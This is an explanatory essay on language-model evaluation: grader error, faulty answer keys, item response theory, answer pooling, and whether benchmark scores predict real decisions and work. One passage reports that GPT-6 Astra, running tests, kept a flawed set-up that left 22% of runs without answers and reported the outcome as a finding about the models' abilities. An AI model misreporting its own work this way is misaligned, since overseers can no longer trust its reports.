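Free replies need a grader, and graders make two kinds of error. Let *a* be the model's true accuracy, *m* the share of correct replies that the grader rejects, and *f* the share of wrong replies that it accepts. Then

observed score = *a*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *a*)*f*.

Suppose that a grader marks 5% of correct answers as wrong (*m*) and 10% of wrong answers as correct (*f*). A model with a true accuracy of 70% then scores 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 69.5%, and one with a true accuracy of 60% scores 61%. The true gap of 10 points shrinks to 8.5. In general, these errors multiply every gap by 1 − *m* − *f*, which statisticians call Youden's J.

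The errors raise low scores and lower high ones. The two kinds of error cancel out when the true accuracy *a* equals *f*/(*m* + *f*), which is 67% here. A model with a true accuracy of 95% would score 90.8%, while one with 20% would score 27%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to undo this. People label a sample of replies, and the tester compares those labels with the grader's marks to estimate *m* and *f*. Rearranging the formula gives

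*a* = (observed score − *f*)/(1 − *m* − *f*).

The correction removes bias but makes the score less precise. With 500 questions and a labelled sample of 100 correct and 100 wrong replies, the corrected score of 70% has a standard error of 3.2 points instead of 2.1. On questions with several acceptable answers, the people labelling the sample must decide whether each reply is acceptable. If they only check whether it matches the key, they will reject the same unlisted answers as the grader, and the estimate of *m* will be too small.

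A grader whose error rates differ between models can reverse their ranking. Suppose model A's true accuracy is 70% and model B's is 68%. B's wrong answers are more persuasive, so the grader accepts 20% of them but only 10% of A's. If the grader also rejects 5% of each model's correct answers (*m* = 5%), A scores 69.5% and B scores 71%.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found large differences of this kind in practice. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, one judge model had a J of 0.38 for replies by Qwen 2.5 and only 0.09 for replies by Gemma 3. At 0.09, a reply's mark hardly depends on whether the reply is right. Fiedler also found a case in which a correction based on one model's replies put the wrong model ahead with high confidence. A tester therefore needs a labelled sample for every model, at least until the error rates prove similar.

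Agreement between graders, measured by kappa, shows whether a different grader would give the same marks. In the cybersecurity audit, GPT-5.4 graded the replies, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 regraded 437,508 of them. The two agreed on 99.6%, with a kappa of 0.99. But most of those replies were easy to grade. When people checked 120 replies chosen for their difficulty, GPT-5.4 was right on 113, or 94%.

Judges disagree more when the standard is a matter of opinion. Messing studied a safety test in which three judge models decided whether 141 replies were acceptable. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and disagreements over particular replies accounted for another 16.7%. In this test and one on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small because they did not account for decisions such as which judge to use.

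Adding questions doesn't reduce the error that comes from the choice of judge, as *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out. Suppose judges' leniency varies with a standard deviation of 3 points. A score of 70% from 500 questions and one randomly chosen judge then has a total standard error of √(2.05² + 3²) = 3.6 points. Using ten times as many questions reduces it only to 3.1. Averaging three judges on the original 500 questions reduces it to 2.7, provided the judges don't share a bias.

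### What each format gains and loses

| Format | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| One choice from a list | A script can mark it without judgement | Lucky guesses |
| Select-all with exact match | A complete set is hard to guess | Near misses count the same as total failures |
| Select-all with partial credit | Each option adds information | The score depends on how the rule treats false choices |
| Free reply | No options to guess from | Grader error |

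Partial credit helps most when models rarely find the complete set of correct options. For example, suppose two models answer 100 questions with six options each, and they judge each option correctly 70% and 75% of the time, with independent errors. Under exact match they score 12% and 18%, and the gap is 1.2 times its standard error. Under per-option credit the gap is 1.9 times its standard error, so exact match would require about 2.6 times as many questions to separate the models equally well. For models that judge 90% and 95% of the options correctly, exact match would require about 1.2 times as many.

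The grader formula can also be used to compare free replies with multiple choice. Guessing among four options has the same effect as a grader that accepts every correct reply and 25% of the wrong ones. It shrinks a 10-point gap in knowledge to 7.5 points, compared with 8.5 for the free-reply grader above. If a grader's two error rates add up to more than 25%, free replies shrink the gap more than multiple choice does. Testers also know the rate of lucky random guesses in advance, and it is the same for every model, but they have to measure a grader's errors. The high agreement figures for answer matching cover only questions with one right answer.

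### Why a wrong key can look reliable

Suppose a model gives acceptable answers to 475 of 500 questions, or 95%. For 50 of those 475, the key leaves out the model's answer, so the model scores 85%. The confidence interval runs from 82% to 88% and excludes the true 95%. With 5,000 questions and the same share of faulty keys, the interval narrows to between 84% and 86%, which makes the tester more confident in the wrong score. Rerunning the model doesn't help if it gives the same answers each time. Two careful graders using the same key will both reject all 50 answers, and their agreement, measured by kappa, will be 1.

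Faulty keys can even raise internal consistency. If some models always protect the data first and others always restore service first, the 50 questions will all favour the same models. KR-20 then rises because scores on the questions correlate, but the correlation reflects a preference unrelated to skill.

One SecEval question is about the security risks of a web application that changes data through GET requests, a type of request meant for fetching pages. The answer key lists A and D, but most of the models chose all four options. According to an automated check against published security guidance, the key omits at least one supported option. Under exact-match scoring, a model that includes the missing option gets zero on every run.

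The answer key may be right even when many models agree on a different answer. The audit flagged questions on which at least half the models with readable replies gave the same answer and it differed from the key. An automated reviewer checked 998 of these questions against authoritative sources and found the key wrong in 238 cases and right in 653.

### What to report

A report of results should let a reader judge each source of error and recalculate the scores under another rule. It should state:

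- the number of questions, the number of independent groups they fall into, and the standard error;
- for each comparison of two models, the question-by-question difference and its standard error;
- the exact model version, the date, the settings and the number of runs per question;
- the full prompt, including what it told the model about how many answers to give;
- the rule for reading replies, the share it couldn't read, and whether those replies counted as wrong;
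- the scoring rule and the version of the key, with the number of answers that each question accepts or requires;
- who or what graded the replies, with *m* and *f* for each model and the size of the labelled sample.

The tester should also publish the raw replies where possible, so that other people can rescore them.

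## Controlling difficulty when the number of right answers varies

A question can be easy in one format and hard in another, even for people with the same knowledge. In *Multiple–True–False Questions Reveal the Limits of the Multiple–Choice Format*, Couch, Hubbard and Brassil (2018) gave similar groups of biology students the same questions in two formats. Students either picked one answer from a list or marked every option true or false. The results suggest that nearly half of the students who could pick the right answer misunderstood something about the other options. Students lose marks for such a mistake on a select-all question but not on a single-answer one.

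### Four scores from the same knowledge

Suppose a model judges each of the six steps in the server question correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. If it has to give one step, it picks at random from those it judged sound, and if it rejected all six, it guesses. If it has to give exactly two, it picks two in the same way and guesses any it lacks. Its score then depends on the version of the question:

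| Version | Chance score | Score of the 90% model |
|---|---|---|
| One sound step | 1/6 = 17% | 71% |
| Two sound steps, either accepted | 2/6 = 33% | 86% |
| Two sound steps, both required, number stated | 1/15 = 6.7% | 64% |
| Two sound steps, both required, number not stated | 1/63 = 1.6% | 53% |

In the first version, the tester replaces copying the data with one more bad step. If copying the data stays in the list but only switching to the standby earns credit, the model scores 43%. In the last version, the guesser picks one of the 2⁶ − 1 = 63 non-empty sets of options.

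The 53% is 0.9⁶, and with fifteen options the score would fall to 0.9¹⁵ = 21%. Errors are often linked, since a model that misreads a question may misjudge several options at once. Linked errors fall on fewer questions, so the exact-match score is higher than these figures.

Models can score lower on a select-all test than on a single-answer test even when its subject is no harder. *Performance and limitations of four large language models in genetic counseling* reports scores of 92% to 96% on single-answer questions about thalassemia, an inherited blood disorder, and 72% to 87% on questions with several answers. The two sets contained different questions, so the gap could come from the format, the content or both. Scores can also rise without any improvement in the models if reviewers add an accepted answer.

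Adding options to a list can lower scores even when all the new options are wrong. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) tested lists of up to 160 options and found that accuracy on a wide range of tasks fell steadily as the lists grew. Removing the options also makes questions harder. In *Stop Worrying about Multiple-Choice*, questions testing factual knowledge were 1.3 to 1.5 standard deviations harder as open questions than as multiple choice.

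### Separating ability from difficulty

Item response theory estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together, from a table of right and wrong answers. The Rasch model, which Truong and colleagues used to search for faulty questions, is its simplest version. The three-parameter model is more flexible:

*P* = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + exp(−*a*(*t* − *b*))).

Here *P* is the chance that a test-taker answers a question correctly, and *t* is the test-taker's ability. The other symbols describe the question:

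- *b* is its difficulty, measured on the same scale as ability.
- *a* is its discrimination, or how steeply the chance of success rises with ability.
- *c* is its guessing floor, the chance of success for someone with very little ability.

Here exp(*x*) is *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. When ability equals difficulty, *P* is halfway between the floor and 1. With the chance scores above as floors, *P* is then 58% when there is one sound step, 67% when there are two and either earns credit, and 51% when both are required and the number of sound steps isn't stated.

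A computer program searches for the values of all these symbols that best fit the observed marks. The scale has no natural zero, so testers often set the average ability to 0 and its standard deviation to 1.

A second good answer that the key doesn't credit breaks this model. The curve rises towards 100% for very able test-takers, but if they choose between two good options at random, they succeed only half the time. A four-parameter model allows for this by adding an upper limit, *u*:

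*P* = *c* + (*u* − *c*) / (1 + exp(−*a*(*t* − *b*))).

An upper limit near 1/2 is a reason to look for a second good answer, though other faults can lower it too.

A high guessing floor also makes each reply less informative. Statisticians measure this with Fisher information. Adding up the information from all the questions and taking 1 divided by the square root gives the approximate standard error of the ability estimate. When ability equals difficulty, the three-parameter model gives

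information = (*a*²/4) × (1 − *c*)/(1 + *c*).

A question with a floor of 1/3 gives half as much information as one that nobody can guess, while a question with a floor of 1/63 gives 97% as much. A tester would need almost twice as many questions with the "either accepted" version to measure ability as precisely, if both versions had the same discrimination and were equally well matched to the model's ability.

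### Choosing the next question

A very easy or very hard question reveals little about a model, because the tester can already predict the result. In adaptive testing, the tester estimates the model's ability after each reply, then asks the question that is most informative at that level. The next question is usually harder after a correct reply and easier after a wrong one.

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, tried this on six models at many stages of their training. They had estimated each question's difficulty and discrimination from the results of 102 other models, using a version without a guessing floor. To check the method, they used a model's result on one benchmark to predict its rank on another that tests the same ability. With ten questions per benchmark, the predictions were off by 20.0 places on average with accuracy on random questions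 and by 10.1 with adaptive testing. With 500 questions, the errors were 9.1 and 8.3 places, so the method helps most when the test is short.

Adaptive selection also avoided many faulty questions, because such questions tend to have low discrimination. A random set of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled questions on average, compared with 0.01 in an adaptive set.

The method works less well for a model that is better than all the models used to estimate the questions' difficulty. If none of the earlier models could answer a group of questions, Hofmann and colleagues have no way to tell which of those questions are hardest. They recommend regularly updating the estimates with results from new models.

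Language-model tests typically have many questions and few test-takers, which makes estimates of the questions' properties imprecise. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) cites a warning by Jiang and colleagues that 30 test-takers are too few to estimate these properties well. Asking the same models again doesn't solve this, because it adds no new test-takers.

A question that doesn't separate the models is uninformative, however large the sample. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, combined MMLU results from more than 6,500 model entries. They estimated zero discrimination for 121 of 270 high school mathematics questions, but for only 5 of 193 high school government and politics questions. The format may explain some of the difference, because the models could not write out their working on the mathematics questions.

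### Partial credit and wrong choices

The models above use only right-or-wrong marks, so they treat a reply with one of two sound steps like a reply with none. A graded response model can use partial credit. For a question with several possible scores, it gives the chance of scoring at least *k* as

*P*(score ≥ *k*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*t* − *bₖ*))),

where *bₖ* is the difficulty of reaching that score. Suppose that *a* = 1, that finding at least one sound step in the server question has a difficulty of −1, and that finding both has a difficulty of 1. A model with an ability of 0 then has a 73% chance of finding at least one and a 27% chance of finding both. The difference, 46%, is its chance of finding exactly one. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), which uses this model for ratings by judge models, notes that with only two possible scores it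 becomes the ordinary two-parameter model.

A tester could instead treat the six options as separate yes-or-no questions. But item response theory assumes that, for a given ability, success on one question is unrelated to success on another, and six judgements about the same failing server don't fit that assumption well.

A nominal response model uses the particular option that a test-taker chose. The psychologist R. Darrell Bock published it in 1972. It gives the chance of choosing option *k* as

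*Pₖ* = exp(*aₖt* + *dₖ*) / Σ exp(*aⱼt* + *dⱼ*),

where the sum runs over all the options. *dₖ* is the option's general appeal, and *aₖ* describes how that appeal changes with ability. Weak test-takers might choose one wrong option and middling ones another, so a wrong answer can show how much someone knows.

Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, applied this idea to 189 language models and 31,554 multiple-choice questions from 14 benchmarks. They recorded the probability each model gave to every option. They also adjusted for how widely each model spreads its probability, any preference it has for certain positions in the list, and any default choice it makes when a question is too hard.

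Knowing which wrong option a model preferred gave, on average, 101% more information than right-or-wrong marks alone, about as much as doubling the number of questions. Fei and colleagues ranked models using only the questions that each model got wrong, and the result was almost the same as the ranking from all the information, with a rank correlation of 0.94. A set of 41 well-chosen questions gave a ranking close to that from the full collection (a Kendall correlation of 0.85).

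Those comparisons use the method's own estimates as the standard, so they don't show that the estimates are right. Fei and colleagues also compared 48 models with their ratings on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two replies. The method's ability estimates had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the ratings, compared with 0.87 for plain accuracy. Bock's original model did worse than plain accuracy, at 0.83 or less, so the method needed its adjustments for models' habits to do better than plain accuracy.

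The method needs probabilities for each option, which many companies don't provide. Fei and colleagues also prevented the models from reasoning before they answered, and used a single measure of ability across all 14 benchmarks. So the results may not apply to a model that reasons at length, or to one that is good at law but poor at physics.

### Models that work from the options

A test-taker can sometimes use the options to find an answer it couldn't have produced without them. For example, on an algebra question it can substitute each option into the equation to see which one works. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) measured this effect with 27 models and 15 benchmarks. The models either received the options before reasoning or answered without any.

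Raman and colleagues report that models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they were given the options first. The gain was larger for reasoning models. OpenAI's o3 had less room to gain because it scored 77% without options.

Lucky guesses would explain part of such a gap. If *F* is the score without options and each question has *k* options, a model that knows the share *F* of the answers and guesses the rest should score *F* + (1 − *F*)/*k*. Raman and colleagues subtract this from the multiple-choice score, *M*:

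*E* = *M* − *F* − (1 − *F*)/*k*.

For example, a model that scores 60% without options should score 70% with four options if it guesses randomly on the rest. If it scores 90%, the other 20 points come from something other than random guessing. Choosing the option nearest to a wrong answer explained only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model succeeded with options and failed without them.

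Some of the gap may come from the grading, because a program checked whether each free reply was mathematically equal to the reference and could reject a good answer in an unexpected form. Using the options is also a legitimate skill when the real task supplies them, as when a doctor chooses between two available drugs.

A tester can reduce the effect by having the model reason before it sees the options and then answer with only a single letter. With this procedure, multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to free-response scores. The procedure doesn't work for models that always reason before answering, because they can reason again once they see the options.

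### Mixing the options of several questions

Answer pooling makes a multiple-choice test harder without adding new questions. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* describes how a tester takes several questions about the same passage, picture or topic and puts all their options into one list. The model must match each question to its answer and can use each option only once. With five questions of four options each, the list has 20 options, and the chance of guessing all five answers falls from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1.9 million.

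In ordinary multiple choice, a model can sometimes reach the answer by rejecting three implausible options. Pooling makes this harder because the shared list of options also contains the answers to other questions. In tests of 18 models on eight benchmarks, every model was less accurate with pooling on every benchmark it was tested on.

On QuALITY, a reading test with long passages, pooling lowered the score of the strongest model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, from 95.5% to 92.3%, and that of the weakest, Qwen2.5-7B, from 70.4% to 46.7%. The gap between them grew from 25 to 46 points. Some models also changed rank. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b led Gemma 3 12B by 3.5 points in the ordinary format but trailed it by 2 points after pooling.

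Longer lists alone don't explain the drop. When the researchers replaced all the wrong options with correct answers from unrelated groups, every language model they tested on QuALITY scored at least as high as in ordinary multiple choice.

Pooling can also give a question a second acceptable answer, because nobody wrote one question's options with the other questions in mind. Three models checked 1,500 pooled questions from QuALITY, and for 113 of the questions (7.5%), at least two of the models identified another acceptable option. Such questions could explain all of the 3.2 points that Gemini 3.8 Flash lost on this benchmark, but only part of the 24 points that Qwen2.5-7B lost.

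The method needs several questions that share a context. The models in this test also answered with little or no reasoning, so scores may drop less for models that can work through the list before answering.

### Questions with no correct option

The researchers removed the right answer from two of the five questions in each QuALITY group, leaving them with no correct option, and told the models that they could answer "none". Gemini 3.8 Flash still chose an option for 17% of these questions, and seven of the eight models with downloadable weights did so for at least 87%. When each question had its own list of options again, with "none of these" printed as one of them, the figures fell to between 10% and 56%. But ten of the eleven models then also answered "none" to more of the questions that did have a right answer.

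Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, replaced the correct option with "None of the above" in suitable MMLU questions. Scores typically fell by 30% to 50%, and DeepSeek-V3 went from 90.8% to 65.7%. When the phrase replaced a wrong option, scores changed little. Replacing the correct option made the test harder but not much less consistent. KR-20, a measure of internal consistency, fell from 0.97 to 0.96 in science and mathematics and from 0.97 to 0.93 in the humanities.

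Such a drop doesn't necessarily mean that a model lacks the knowledge. Tam and colleagues trained a small Llama model further on questions of this kind. Its score when "None of the above" was correct rose from 28.5% to 57.7%, while its score on ordinary questions barely changed. But its score when the phrase was a wrong option fell from 64.1% to 54.7%, so the training had partly taught it to choose the phrase more often.

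The question writer also has to check that none of the remaining options is acceptable. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the right answer in 100 medical questions with "None of the other answers". After a clinician reviewed them, only 68 were kept as questions for which the new option was correct. On those 68, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 93% to 84% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 81% to 43%. Bedi and colleagues see this as a sign that models rely on familiar patterns, but the training result suggests that a habit of avoiding the new option could also contribute.

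In *When All Options Are Wrong*, Góral and Wiśnios (2024) gave models simple addition questions with two wrong options and no "none" option. Qwen-Math-7B gave the right sum or declined to choose 96.5% of the time, but a version trained to follow instructions did so only 8% of the time. The two versions share a base model, so the difference probably comes more from following the format than from skill at addition. People can also miss that no option is right, and fifty volunteers noticed it in an average of two out of three such questions.

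### Matching difficulty across formats

The most direct way to measure the effect of a format is to ask the same questions in both formats. In *An experimental comparison of multiple-choice and short-answer questions*, Mee, Pandian and colleagues (2023) turned 71 multiple-choice questions into short-answer questions and randomly assigned the versions to medical examinees. No examinee saw both versions of a question, and the short-answer versions were generally harder. A language model can answer both versions in separate sessions without remembering the first, so the tester can compare its two scores question by question.

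When two tests have different questions, the tester can link them through models that took both. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) examined a link between MMLU and MMLU-Pro that relied on only six models, and estimated that it would take 23 to 31 models to detect a 10% departure from the expected relationship. These models should cover a wide range of ability and come from different developers.

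Even with enough models in common, the two tests may not measure the same thing. Takayama and Shimizu compared 22 models that appeared on two MMLU leaderboards. One leaderboard recorded the probability a model gave the correct option, and the other recorded whether its answer was right. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 60% scores 0.6 on the first and normally 1 on the second. Ability estimates were generally higher with right-or-wrong scoring, though the size and direction of the difference varied between models and subjects.

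Chance correction is simpler, because it needs only the score and the chance score:

corrected score = (score − chance score) / (1 − chance score).

This gives 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect score. For the model that judges 90% of the options correctly, it changes the four scores of 71%, 86%, 64% and 53% to 66%, 79%, 62% and 52%. The gap between the highest and lowest shrinks only from 33 points to 27, because the correction removes lucky guesses but not the extra judgements that a select-all question requires. The correction also doesn't work in this form for open questions, which have no fixed list of options to guess from.

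A tester should therefore report scores separately for each number of correct answers, and separate questions that require all the answers from those that accept any one. Otherwise the average score depends on the mix of question types. If 80% of a test's questions have one sound step and 20% require both of two unstated steps, the same model scores 68%, compared with 57% if the proportions are reversed.

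The tester also has to re-estimate a question's difficulty whenever the answer key changes. In the server example, accepting the second answer raised the success rate from 55% to 95%. If all the models had an ability of 0, the Rasch difficulty would fall from −0.2 to −2.9. An adaptive test that still used the old value would give the question to models far too strong for it and overestimate their ability when they answered correctly.

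## What the scores show about complex decisions

If a tester has corrected the keys, measured the graders' errors and allowed for difficulty, a score of 95% on questions like the one about the failing server shows that the model can usually pick a sound first step when someone has described the situation and listed six steps. A company needs to know more than that before it puts the model in charge of its servers overnight.

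The argument against relying on such a score has three premises:

1. Making a complex decision includes framing the problem, seeking information, producing options, weighing aims and revising the plan after feedback.
2. A question with a fixed answer key supplies or omits most of these.
3. A score is good evidence only about the abilities that the test makes a model use.

If all three are true, the 95% is weak evidence that the model makes complex decisions well.

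### The five parts of a decision

The engineer's real problem might begin with a customer complaining that an order has vanished. The engineer has to work out that the fault is in the disk and not the payment system, find out whether the standby is up to date, and think of possible steps. The engineer then has to decide how many sales are worth losing to protect the data, and change the plan if the standby starts to show errors too.

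Not every hard decision has all five parts. The hospital board that planned cancer treatment had a short list of standard treatments to choose from. Experienced people may also skip comparing options. When the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues interviewed fire commanders in the 1980s, they found that commanders rarely weighed one plan against another. The commanders usually recognised the kind of fire, thought of one plan and imagined whether it would work. The first premise is therefore best read as a checklist, and a tester has to find out which parts a particular job involves.

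The second premise is mostly true, but the formats differ:

| Part of the decision | Single-answer question | Select-all question | Open question, any acceptable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing the problem | Supplied | Supplied | Supplied |
| Seeking information | Supplied | Supplied | Supplied |
| Producing options | Supplied | Supplied | Tested |
| Weighing aims | Settled by the key | Not needed | Allowed but not scored |
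| Revising after feedback | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted |

A select-all question makes the model judge every option, but it still supplies the options. An open question that accepts any sound answer tests whether the model can think of a step itself. It also avoids penalising a model for putting data ahead of sales. But a model that weighs the two gets the same mark as one that always protects the data without considering sales.

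The parts that these formats leave out can decide whether the work succeeds. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set the limit on reply length too low for the models it was testing, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra had this feedback, but it reported the result as a key finding about the models' abilities instead of revising the set-up. On framing, Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. That is one commentator's judgement of one model, but a test that states the task precisely couldn't confirm or refute it.

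A model can score higher on a test of one part of a decision and still succeed less often at the whole decision. Suppose a decision succeeds only if the model frames the problem, gathers the facts, chooses a good step and corrects its mistakes, and suppose success at each part is independent of the others. Model A chooses well 95% of the time and manages each of the other parts 80% of the time. Model B chooses well 85% of the time and manages each of the others 90% of the time. A leads by 10 points on a test of choosing, but B succeeds in 62% of whole decisions (0.85 × 0.9³) and A in 49% (0.95 × 0.8³).

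### Predicting what a test does not resemble

The third premise is the weakest. A test can predict an ability it doesn't exercise if that ability is correlated with what the test measures. The wartime air force tests strongly predicted who would complete pilot training, though they involved no flying. The example above gave A and B opposite strengths by design. But if real models that choose well nearly always frame and revise well too, a test of choosing alone is a good predictor of how well they handle the whole decision.

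Some evidence suggests that scores can predict results outside the test. Fei and colleagues ranked models using multiple-choice questions, and the rankings had a correlation of 0.92 with people's votes on Arena. But a vote for the better of two replies is very different from the result of a decision, and the air force's scores were far worse at predicting accidents than at predicting who finished training. Testers therefore need to check separately how well scores predict each result that matters.

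The check also has to cover the models that people are actually choosing between. A correlation across all models, weak and strong, can nearly vanish among the leaders. If the correlation is *r* across the whole range, and the leaders' scores have only a fraction *k* of the full standard deviation, the correlation among the leaders is about

*rk* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*k*²),

provided the relationship is a straight line with the same scatter throughout. With *r* at 0.8 and *k* at one quarter, it is 0.32. The test would then be useful for rejecting weak models and nearly useless for choosing among good ones.

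Small samples make this hard to settle. With six models, an observed correlation of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.98. With 30 models, the interval is 0.62 to 0.90.

The correlation between test scores and other abilities can also weaken over time. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reward the model for correct ones during training. It warned that progress on tasks that are harder to verify may not have accelerated in the same way. If developers train models mainly on questions that can be marked with an answer key, scores on those questions can rise faster than the abilities they used to predict.

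To settle the matter, researchers would need to give the keyed test to a few dozen models of similar age, from several developers, and also have them make real or realistic decisions from start to finish. Similar ages matter because newer models tend to be better at everything, which produces a correlation even between unrelated skills. The researchers would fit the relationship between test scores and decision quality on some of the models, use it to predict the results of the rest, and then repeat this with the next generation. If the predictions held up among the strongest models, the third premise would be false for that test, and the test's lack of realism wouldn't matter much.

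### The case for and against multiple choice

Balepur and colleagues argue that multiple choice should stop being the standard format for evaluating language models, though they would keep it for some purposes. One reason they give is that it doesn't match how people use the models. Multiple choice makes up 32% of the tasks in HELM, a broad collection of language-model tests, and a much larger share of the two collections mentioned at the start. In a set of ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, they estimate that only 7.2% of requests asked the model to validate something (4.3% to evaluate it and 2.9% to compare it with something else). In WildChat, another set of conversations, 6.3% of requests were factual questions. They conclude that more than 90% of requests are probably for code, writing, explanations and other things that a model has to produce.

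These figures show that the tests differ from people's requests, but the tests could still be informative if their scores predict performance well. The conversations are also several years old. A model that now works alone for hours makes many choices that no user asked for, such as which of two repairs to keep, so validation may be more common in its work than in people's requests.

Balepur and colleagues also argue that a model that picks good answers won't necessarily produce good ones, since earlier studies found models inconsistent between the two. They draw on Bloom's taxonomy, a scale of educational goals that runs from recalling, understanding and applying knowledge up to analysing, evaluating and creating. Education researchers have found it hard to write multiple-choice questions for the upper three levels, which complex decisions need most.

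They would keep the format for reading comprehension and for validating objective facts. A test of picking the better answer suits models used only for validation well, such as a judge model or a program that ranks search results.

Medical workflows often require a choice among predefined options, as Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*. They gave 1,273 MedQA questions to 13 decision models, which return a probability for each option, and to 15 configurations of ordinary language models. The best configuration scored 96.86%. When a decision model gave its answer a probability of at least 90%, it was wrong between 1.71% and 12.77% of the time, depending on the model. A hospital could use this error rate to decide when a person should check the answer, and the rate would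 be much harder to obtain from free text. Freyer and colleagues say they chose MedQA for a controlled comparison and not as a comprehensive measure of clinical reasoning.

A fair keyed question is also more informative when a model fails it than when it passes. If a model can't tell that deleting the logs is a bad step when that option is listed, nobody should expect it to avoid the step unprompted. A model that passes still hasn't been tested on the other parts of the decision.

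Balepur and colleagues propose that the model choose an option and then explain its choice. A grader could then give partial credit for a well-argued answer that doesn't match the key. In the single-answer version of the server question, a model that chooses to copy the data could explain that the company can win back lost sales but not lost orders, and the grader would see that it had weighed both aims. But someone must define what counts as a good explanation, and a model can write a convincing one that had nothing to do with its choice.

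### When people use the model's advice

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) compared models' medical knowledge with how much it helped the people using them in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. They gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what to do, from treating it at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors had written the ten cases and agreed on the answers. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

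| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

The people with a model did no better than the control group on either question. The transcripts show that some participants left out important symptoms and some didn't act on a correct suggestion. A model working alone received the full case description, but when a participant used it, the participant had to decide which facts to mention and the model had to identify and request any that were missing. Bean and colleagues found that neither exam-style medical questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted these failures.

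Doctors listed several relevant conditions for each case, but only one level of urgency counted as right. Some participants may therefore have lost marks for a defensible choice between two neighbouring levels. That can't explain the drop from 94.9% to below 34.5%, because it happened on the question about conditions, which had several right answers.

The study tested models from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking questions. It is still the clearest evidence that people can make poor decisions when they rely on a model that scores well on knowledge.

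### When the work is real or hard to score

Epoch AI tests models on work its own staff do, such as planning research, analysing data and designing graphics, and grades the results by the standard it applies to employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the results for six models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, but when people graded the staff tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings.

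The newer versions of the two models tied on the index despite a large gap on the real work. The previous versions showed the opposite pattern. GPT-6 Astra had 166 points on the index and Fable 5.1 had 164, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, but Hong and colleagues found that both averaged 65% on the real work.

Some of that mismatch comes from combining several abilities into one number. Lee shows that GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Fable 5.1 in mathematics but behind it in software engineering (164 to 167). Some of it is probably noise, since the October comparison covered only five categories of work at a single organisation. A mismatch among leading models is also to be expected if the index predicts real work well across the whole range of models but poorly among the best ones.

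METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI, has compared how models perform on tasks that a computer can score and on tasks that a person must judge. It measures ability by time horizon, the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

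Models are improving at tasks that need judgement, but they are further behind on these than on other tasks. In one, models had to design a new evaluation of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The newest models have risen from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations within about a year, so these results don't show a fixed limit.

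A gap between scores on checkable and uncheckable tasks might partly reflect the grading. Experts could disagree about whether an evaluation is useful, so a model could lose marks because its design didn't suit the tastes of METR's staff. But the rejection of every design is hard to explain by taste alone.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that the time horizons implied by benchmarks, at an 80% success rate, are 33 times those in OpenAI's data on its internal work and 41 times those in Google's. Naam suggests that tests with mechanical scoring favour clear-cut tasks. The multiples are rough, because Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from models' scores on Epoch's index, and critics have suggested that some of the internal tasks were impossible. The evidence that benchmark horizons are longer is stronger than the evidence for how much longer they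 are, since Newsroom America notes that OpenAI also reported weaker results on its employees' tasks than on METR's more verifiable ones.

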